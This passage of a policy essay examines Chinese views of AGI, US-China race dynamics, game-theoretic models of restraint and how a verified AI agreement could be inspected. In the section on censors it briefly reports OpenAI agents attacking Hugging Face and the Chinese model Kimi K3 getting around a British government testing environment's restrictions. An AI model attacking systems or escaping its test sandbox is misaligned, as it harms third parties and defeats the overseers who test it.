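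The first article, published in 1988, urged China to feel "some sense of urgency" about American software for military decisions. Few others followed until 2015. Interest then grew after the Pentagon announced a plan to keep its military lead with new technology, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best Go players. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University used AlphaGo to argue that falling behind in military AI was worse than falling behind in earlier technologies. "Once we can’t catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote, because a war might come first.

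Hu's argument resembles the American claim that a lead in AI could be decisive. But he was writing in 2016 about command systems, and he concluded that China had to catch up. The study finds much admiration for American AI in these articles and more interest in catching up than in overtaking. A few writers disagreed with the enthusiasts, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that adopting AI too hastily could bring confusion and disorder to the armed forces.

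The sample probably overstates enthusiasm, since people who doubt the value of military AI are less likely to write articles about it. It also contains no secret documents and does not represent the armed forces' official position. The anxiety is still informative, because Chinese officers who only wanted to impress readers with China's strength would gain little from exaggerating America's.

Chinese defence experts might, however, exaggerate American military AI to get a bigger budget. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found signs of such exaggeration in *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*. The paper reviews 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 in which Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics discussed how AI would affect military strength and the risk of war. These experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because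 they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compares this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than they did.

The experts also worried that AI would make war more likely. They feared AI could cause miscalculation, weaken China's ability to retaliate and leave it less time to respond to an attack. They often cited America's lead as a reason to speed up Chinese research. An American slowdown might weaken that argument, but CSET said it was unclear whether China would hold back in response.

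Both samples end before ChatGPT's effects on policy became clear, so they cannot show what strategists think about AGI now. Since then, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, American models have become powerful tools for hacking, and armies have used AI in the war with Iran. Chen can observe developments that Hu mostly had to forecast. Chinese models have also come much closer to the American frontier. Strategists may therefore be more afraid of American AI than they were in 2020 but more confident that China can catch up.

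### What surveys can add

There is little survey evidence on Chinese researchers' views of AGI. The best-known comparison comes from 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who had been undergraduates in China gave a median of 28 years for an even chance of this, compared with 76 years for those who had studied in the United States.

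The survey result counts against the idea that Chinese researchers are too practical to believe in AGI. But many respondents who had studied in China may have been working abroad, and forecasts everywhere have changed greatly since 2016. The survey also doesn't measure the Politburo's views.

Ordinary Chinese people seem to like AI more than Americans do. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 23,685 adults in 32 countries, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The survey included about 1,000 people from each of these two countries, and the Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the general population. Dreyer (2026), in *Whose AI Will Rule The World?*, also describes the Chinese as more optimistic. People who like AI products don't necessarily expect AGI, but they may give the government less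 reason to slow down.

In a 2024 poll by Tsinghua University, 87.5 percent of respondents thought the United States aimed to contain China. Because the Chinese government censors the news, the answers partly reflect what it has told people. Even so, a Chinese leader who accepted an American proposal to limit AI would have to explain that decision to a public that largely suspects American motives.

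### Where Thompson's specialists differ

Thompson interviewed a dozen specialists on China and AI in September 2026. They gave different answers about how the two countries see the technology, partly because they were describing different groups of people.

Sheehan talks mainly about China's political leaders. He says they now care about AI far more than any other technology, but value it because it can improve many industries. He says Americans relate each new mathematical result or safety incident to whether AGI is close, while China's leaders have not already concluded that it is.

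Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, and calls himself an outlier for this view. He says they see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard work on safety to American laboratories and then copy it. Sheehan and Chorzempa can both be right, because a company can pursue AGI under a government that mainly wants better factories. Their views would conflict only if Beijing adopted the companies' goal.

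In an essay Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab contrasts the two countries, as Sheehan does, but she writes about their researchers. Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to develop slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, whereas American researchers more often imagine software rapidly improving itself. She suggests that these views may reflect what each country already has, since China is strong in manufacturing and America has more chips. If she is right, Chinese researchers may become more interested in rapidly self-improving software as their supply of chips grows.

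Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk explains the American side by saying that science fiction shaped the people who build AI there. Sheehan doubts the most dramatic part of the race narrative, that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, but he accepts that the two countries face a real prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint would be hard to achieve.

Thompson concludes that it is now less certain that China does not take AGI seriously. Most of his evidence comes from laboratories, so it is weaker evidence that Xi has changed his mind.

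### Censors and foreign readers

All these sources share the problem that people in China cannot write freely about their leaders' plans. Liu broke off his description of a communist future, saying he was worried about the censors. In *China's Thickening Information Fog*, Victor (2024) writes that China has been a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949. A shortage of Chinese articles about winning an AGI race might therefore mean either that few people want such a race or that editors would not print the articles.

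In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that the race narrative makes each country interpret the other's precautions as threats. She recommends small steps such as exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI accidents. Xiao works at Tsinghua and wrote in English, presumably for foreign readers, and her argument suits a government that wants fewer American restrictions. It may be correct, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials say to one another.

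Qing Yuan and Chen wrote in Chinese for Party readers, which makes their essays better evidence. But the essays also serve China's diplomacy, because a threat that no country can handle alone helps Beijing argue for the new international AI organisation it has set up in Shanghai. Official writers also prefer to illustrate the danger with American accidents. The review in the cyberspace regulator's magazine describes the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and adds that a Chinese model helped resolve the crisis. Yet The Straits Times reported that in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government testing environment.

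Rules that burden Chinese companies are more convincing evidence of Beijing's views than warnings about American ones. In May 2026 the regulator issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents. In July Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would hurt companies that depend on foreign users, so adopting them would suggest that Beijing had begun to see its best models as strategic assets and may think AI is decisive.

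### How American race talk reaches China

Chinese beliefs about AGI also depend on what Americans say. The August column on Sina Finance retold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, including his claims that AGI will probably arrive by 2030 and that automated researchers could then make ten years of progress in one. It presented the growth of computing clusters as the start of a technological contest between nations. Chinese officials who read such accounts could adopt the beliefs about AGI that *Situational Awareness* attributes to them.

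This has happened before in a milder form. The Lancaster study reports that Chinese strategists saw two White House papers on AI in 2016 as a sign that America was making AI a national strategy. China's own plan, published in July 2017, had much in common with the American papers. The papers may not have caused the plan, because AlphaGo had shocked China in the same year, but Chinese planners had clearly noticed them.

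Chinese publications relay American fears about AI safety too. The Sina column also explained the idea of existential risk. In September, Global Times reported warnings by three Anthropic researchers that runaway AI could destroy humanity within the decade; *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the article. The regulator's magazine reported that OpenAI had slowed some research on its Astra model after a safety evaluation.

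Chinese leaders are therefore hearing from Americans both that AGI will determine who rules the world and that it might kill everyone. Which message they believe may depend on what American companies and officials do next. If American officials call superintelligence too dangerous to build but help American companies build it faster, Chinese leaders will have good reason to treat the warnings as a trick. If the United States accepted burdensome limits, the warnings would be more believable, although China might still refuse to accept limits too.

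## How much a verified restraint agreement must assume about China

Nobody can be sure what Beijing wants, so the United States needs an agreement that is worth signing even if China might cheat. Inspections limit the damage from cheating and make it less tempting. How much they help depends on what each government wants, what inspectors can check and how soon they would notice a violation.

### Which game the two governments are playing

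The race could be a prisoner's dilemma, or it could be a trust dilemma, in which each government prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out what determines which one it is.

In their model, which the RAND Corporation published, two countries each develop AI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects risk. One country is certain to reach AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country makes both lose c, which stands for catastrophes such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

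A country that accelerates alone raises its expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this increase is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, neither country gains by abandoning a shared slowdown, but a two-sided race is also stable because a country whose rival is racing still does better to race.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 30 percent chance of coming first. If both hold back, each has an even chance of coming first and expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 76, a gain of 16, before subtracting the expected loss from catastrophe. If that loss is 10, it still expects 66 and does better to accelerate. If the loss is 30, it expects only 46, so each country does better to hold back as long as the other does.

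Which game applies therefore depends on what Chinese leaders believe. A Politburo that thought AGI would be decisive and easy to control would be in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that feared losing control might prefer a shared slowdown. Officials who see AI as ordinary industrial technology would consider both the prize and the danger small, and the model doesn't determine which is smaller.

Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs, but one government that takes the danger lightly is enough to start a race. Suppose the United States rates the harm of a catastrophe at 30 and China rates it at 10. China then does better to accelerate whatever the United States does, and the United States, expecting this, accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that unequal payoffs could change the result. They also cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through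 its economy than about developing frontier models. If so, it would gain less from coming first and have less reason to break a slowdown.

The model may also overstate the case for racing, because it assumes that the loss from catastrophe is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country that holds back alone therefore gains no safety. If the loss were greater when both raced, by more than 16 in the example above, America would do better to hold back even if China raced. The response assumption, that China will race whatever Washington does, would then not be enough to justify racing.

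Abraham and colleagues also model the countries choosing again each round, with some chance that AGI arrives in any given round. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat can sustain a slowdown even when the prize outweighs the danger, provided AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development benefits each country more in the meantime than a two-sided race. The threat is useless, though, if neither country can tell when the other has accelerated. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, could also create conditions for cooperation.

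In an earlier model, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams racing to build powerful AI decide how much safety to give up for speed. The danger grows with the teams' enmity, which is how bad each thinks it would be if another team won. The assumption that China seeks global dominance has a similar effect on American policy, because people who think a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe will risk one to prevent that victory.

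In the same model, the danger can also grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that learns it is slightly behind may cut safety to catch up. This suggests that showing rivals who is ahead, without also imposing limits, could make a race more dangerous. The result doesn't count against inspections that enforce an agreed limit, because the teams in the model cannot agree on limits.

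Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two premises that might lead someone to favour racing: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put their survival first. They argue that on these premises a race would make war, loss of control and the erosion of liberal democracy more likely, so the United States and China should both prefer restraint. They call the situation a trust dilemma.

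This conclusion assumes that Beijing accepts both its premises and the view of the dangers behind it. Chinese leaders who believed that superintelligence would give them a decisive advantage, and that they could control it, would have much less reason to hold back. China's leaders may also care more about the Party's survival than the country's, and fear that an American victory would end Party rule. In that case they could still prefer mutual restraint, but would need more confidence that America would keep to it.

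### How sure each government would need to be

Suppose an agreement that both countries keep is worth 10 to the United States, a two-sided race is worth 0, and holding back while China secretly races is worth −20. These numbers are invented. If p is the probability that China reciprocates, signing is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) on average. Refusing to sign is worth 0, because both countries then race. Signing is better if p is above about 67 percent.

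Now suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation early enough for America to resume its programme with a loss of 2. America then loses an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 if China violates the agreement. The required probability of Chinese compliance falls to 3.8/13.8, or about 28 percent, so America could sensibly sign even if it thought China would probably cheat.

Inspections also make China less likely to cheat. Suppose Beijing values a kept agreement at 10, a successful secret programme at 20, and getting caught at −2. Without inspections, a purely self-interested Beijing would cheat. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching it, cheating is worth only 0.2 on average, so Beijing does better to comply. The agreement therefore holds even though this government would cheat without inspections.

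False alarms raise the required probability again. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest China 10 percent of the time, and America responds as it would to a real violation, the benefit of an honest partner falls from 10 to 8.8 and the required probability rises to 30 percent. If they wrongly accuse an honest China half the time, it rises to 49 percent.

Even rare false alarms add up over a long agreement. A 10 percent chance of one each year becomes a 65 percent chance of at least one over ten years. Alarms are also more likely to be false when the partner is more trustworthy. If Americans were 95 percent sure China was complying, and inspectors caught 90 percent of violations but wrongly accused an honest partner 10 percent of the time, about two-thirds of alarms would be false. The two governments would therefore need a way to investigate an alarm before either resumed racing.

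The result also depends on what America expects from a race. If Americans think they will win and value the race at 5 instead of 0, they need to be 64 percent sure that China will comply, even with good inspections. Confidence in winning can therefore be as much of an obstacle to an agreement as distrust of Beijing. By the same reasoning, a country that expects to lose is more willing to sign.

Beijing has to make a similar calculation about Washington. Inspectors could reassure it about secret American cheating, but could not stop a future president from openly withdrawing. Suppose China would lose 8 if America withdrew, because China had slowed its laboratories and opened its data centres to foreigners. If withdrawal were Beijing's only worry, it would need to be at least 44 percent sure that America would stay. Better inspections would not lower this figure, but terms that let China recover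 its position could. If those terms reduced the loss to 3, the figure would fall to 23 percent.

| Situation | How sure the government must be of the other side |
|---|---|
| America, no inspections | 67% |
| America, inspectors catch 90% of violations in time | 28% |
| The same, with 10% false alarms | 30% |
| The same, with 50% false alarms | 49% |
| America, 90% detection and no false alarms, but values a race at 5 | 64% |
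| Beijing, fearing only an American withdrawal that costs it 8 | 44% |

Because the payoffs are invented, the percentages show only which changes matter. If America's loss from falling behind through undetected violations is set at 1,000, the threshold is much higher, about 91 percent with 90 percent detection. People who believe in decisive strategic advantage would choose a loss of roughly that size, so their result depends almost entirely on the violations that inspectors miss.

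### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement focus on computing power. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that training frontier models requires huge amounts of it and large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them.

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres were doing only what their owners said, and that there were no undeclared ones. The second task is harder, because failing to find a secret data centre doesn't prove that none exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses this difficulty and the conflict between transparency and security, but concludes that verification may be workable.

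Governments can already do some of this without permission. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent check among several. Satellites can find a large data centre and, as in Epoch AI's study of the Horinger site, give a rough idea of its power, but they can't show whether its computers are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

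Closer checks require cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. These inspections could start immediately if both governments allowed them. The chips could instead prove their location remotely, which would mean fewer visits but require both sides to trust the hardware.

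Methods for checking what the chips are doing are less developed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* outlines a system that rival states could add to existing data centres without exposing their private data. It is a working draft, and its author asks experts to point out mistakes. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project, in its own assessment of verification for *AI 2040*, concedes that many essential systems do not exist yet.

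### Four proposals for restraint

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo's team relies on controlling chips. The United States and China would jointly supervise the supply of new chips and search for existing ones, using customer records and the size and power use of data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team expects to find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. The two governments would move these to licensed data centres and could send auditors to each other's sites. They would then raise the permitted level of AI capability together. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

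The team also tries to protect each country if the other withdraws. After several years of the agreement, both would have far more chips, so a new race could be faster than the one the agreement had replaced. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two remedies. Each country could hold a switch that disabled the other's new data centres, or each could build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a world war, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either remedy would reduce the advantage of leaving, but both governments would have to accept that a rival could shut down very valuable infrastructure.

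*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train a model and check compliance by tracking chips and their use. It would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. People could still use current AI systems.

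A ban on research is much harder to check than a cap on training, because a few people can develop an important idea without a large data centre. The ban would depend on the Chinese government policing its own researchers. It could probably do so, but foreigners would have trouble telling whether it was enforcing the ban or hiding the work. A treaty that bans research also depends more on what Beijing believes about the dangers of AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with the signatories' alarm that superintelligence would kill everyone. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, but has said nothing close to that.

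Other RAND researchers propose verifying compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers of checks, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. A violator would have to evade every layer. If each layer had a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, six independent layers would together catch about 95 percent of violations. But if several layers could fail for the same reason, leaving the equivalent of three independent layers, they would catch about 78 percent.

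The layers may also work less well in China than in America. An American engineer who discovered a secret training run could tell a journalist or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer who did the same would risk a long prison sentence. An agreement that relied heavily on whistleblowers would therefore expose American cheating more reliably than Chinese cheating, so the United States would have more reason to insist on monitoring devices and physical inspections.

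William MacAskill's proposal, which Forethought published in January 2026, starts with a much smaller commitment. The United States would announce that it would pause frontier AI development for one month once AI crossed certain thresholds. It would use the month to draft treaties with other countries, and any country that also verifiably paused could send delegates.

MacAskill reasons that America would keep its lead through a pause this short if the lead was longer than a month, so it could begin without knowing what China would do. China would have an extra month to catch up or steal American models, although he expects countries to gain more by taking part. The treaties would still have to solve every verification problem. He also thinks the United States would probably have the final word, which would make the convention easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

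| Proposal | What it limits | How countries would check | What it still assumes about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI capabilities, which rise at an agreed pace | Chip tracking, audits of licensed data centres, monitoring devices | Beijing would accept a tie and open its sites; a hidden project would stay small |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, checks on chip use, measures to enforce the research ban | Beijing fears superintelligence enough to stop its own researchers |
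| RAND's layered verification | Whatever large-scale AI rules the parties choose | Six overlapping checks on chips, sites and people | Beijing would admit the devices and could not defeat every layer |
| MacAskill's convention | Frontier development for one month | Countries must show that they have paused to attend | Beijing would find a seat worth a month's pause |

These proposals require Beijing to see enough benefit in restraint to sign, and to be unable to hide a programme large enough to matter. None of them requires China to be honest or to have given up its ambitions.

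### A determined cheat with better algorithms

A hidden Chinese project would defeat an agreement only if it got far enough ahead before anyone noticed. Critics often argue that verification will fail if the government is determined to cheat, because inspectors would certainly miss something in a country as large as China, with its powerful security service. But a project that inspectors missed at first would still need electricity, cooling, staff and replacement chips, any of which could give it away. It would also compete with legal projects that had far more computing power.

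The hidden project could still be sizeable, however. In one version of the *AI 2040* scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. That is only a quarter of one percent of the world's computing power at the start of 2029 (around 200 million H100 equivalents), but six times as much as Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres today, has. Whether the project would be dangerous depends on how much computing power superintelligence requires.

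Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Suppose that training one now would take every AI chip in China. A hidden site with 1.5 percent of those chips could train it once algorithms became 67 times more efficient. That gain would take just under four years if efficiency tripled every year, or a little over ten if it grew by 50 percent a year.

Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that a project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. By my simple calculation, that is true only if algorithms improve slowly. The team does try to slow that improvement, and plans to make progress mainly by adding chips. A hidden laboratory would find such progress harder to match, because it can copy published ideas for free but can't copy a data centre.

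This policy conflicts with another part of the plan, which requires companies to publish their AI research so that outsiders can check its safety. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict the spread of such research and put Chinese officials in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the algorithm and could use it in secret. The agreement would hold only if each government feared misaligned AI enough not to run the algorithm even when nobody could find out.

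Verification can therefore replace trust in China only while dangerous AI needs more computing power than a country can hide. After that, an agreement would again depend on what Beijing wanted and feared. Aschenbrenner's worry about a sudden breakout would then be justified for every government with a few good researchers, including China's.

### Whether Beijing would admit inspectors

Another objection is that Beijing would never let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Its treaty record is mixed, since it has accepted hundreds of visits to its chemical plants but has been much more guarded about nuclear weapons. Large data centres are easier to inspect than mobile missiles in one respect, because satellites can already see them and inspectors would not reveal their location to an attacker.

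Inspectors could still learn secrets Beijing wants to protect, including the design of its models, its military's work on the same computers and the weaknesses of its chips. Friedman argues that the parties to a supposedly trustless agreement must still trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the initial declarations of computing power and the people who settle disputes. The parties must also trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

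Some of these problems have partial solutions. A monitoring device could report only whether a data centre had broken a rule, and each side could take apart randomly chosen devices to look for hidden functions. But somebody would still have to decide whether a strange reading came from a broken sensor or a forbidden training run. American companies would also have to admit Chinese auditors, and the companies' objections could block an agreement before Beijing had to decide on it.

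If Beijing refused, America would not have to slow down, because it could make its limits conditional on inspections. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that talks will succeed, but a weak reason not to offer them. A refusal would also be informative if the proposed checks revealed little that could help a spy or attacker, but much less so if Washington had demanded unlimited access to Chinese sites while closing its own.

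Delay is a more serious problem. Kokotajlo's median forecast in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox. If monitoring equipment takes one or two years to prepare, governments that wait for an agreement before building it may be too late. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the official US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. That would not commit either country to a slowdown, so it requires fewer assumptions about Beijing than any of the four proposals.

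### How racing could create the rival it assumes

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the United States could provoke the race with China that it fears. The paper finds no clear public sign that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence, and says that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. But it warns that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the American race narrative takes hold.

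China could join an AI race without any change in its ambitions. American officials might announce that whoever wins at AI will dominate the world, and fund their laboratories accordingly. Chinese leaders who had thought of AI as a way to improve factories would then have to consider what America would do with a decisive advantage. They might move chips and researchers to a central project as a precaution, and Americans who saw the project might conclude that China had been racing all along.

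Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in such a race. The first is that America could lose. The second is war, because a government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. They think such an attack is less likely for now, since leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction won't risk nuclear war to prevent it. The third is that competition would leave too little time to make AI safe, and humanity would lose control of it. Aschenbrenner hoped that America could use a lead to slow down and work on safety, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would choose to.

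There is some evidence that American behaviour affects Chinese AI policy. Chinese defence experts have cited America's lead as a reason to speed up research, and restrictions on chip sales accelerated China's effort to make its own chips. But Rendall and colleagues do not show that race rhetoric has led Beijing to start an AGI project. Chinese leaders might also take AGI seriously simply because American models keep improving. In that case, continued progress by American companies could provoke a race even if American politicians stopped talking about one.

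The argument also doesn't show that an agreement would succeed. Rendall and colleagues are doubtful about limiting AI capabilities, because they expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. They put more hope in sharing research on AI safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States benefited too, because an accidental Soviet launch could have destroyed both countries.

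Sharing safety research requires only that Beijing want to keep control of its AI systems, which fits almost everything Xi has said about AI. But sharing would not slow AI development in either country. Some methods that make AI more obedient also make it more useful to an army or a police force, so American officials would have to decide which research was safe to share with a rival.

If America races and China follows, that won't show who was right about China. People who think Beijing will race whatever Washington does expect that outcome, and so do people who think an American race would provoke a Chinese one. They disagree only about what China would do if America held back or seriously offered to. Joint work on monitoring equipment would be a small first step toward finding out, since Beijing would have to decide whether to let foreigners test the equipment in a Chinese data centre.
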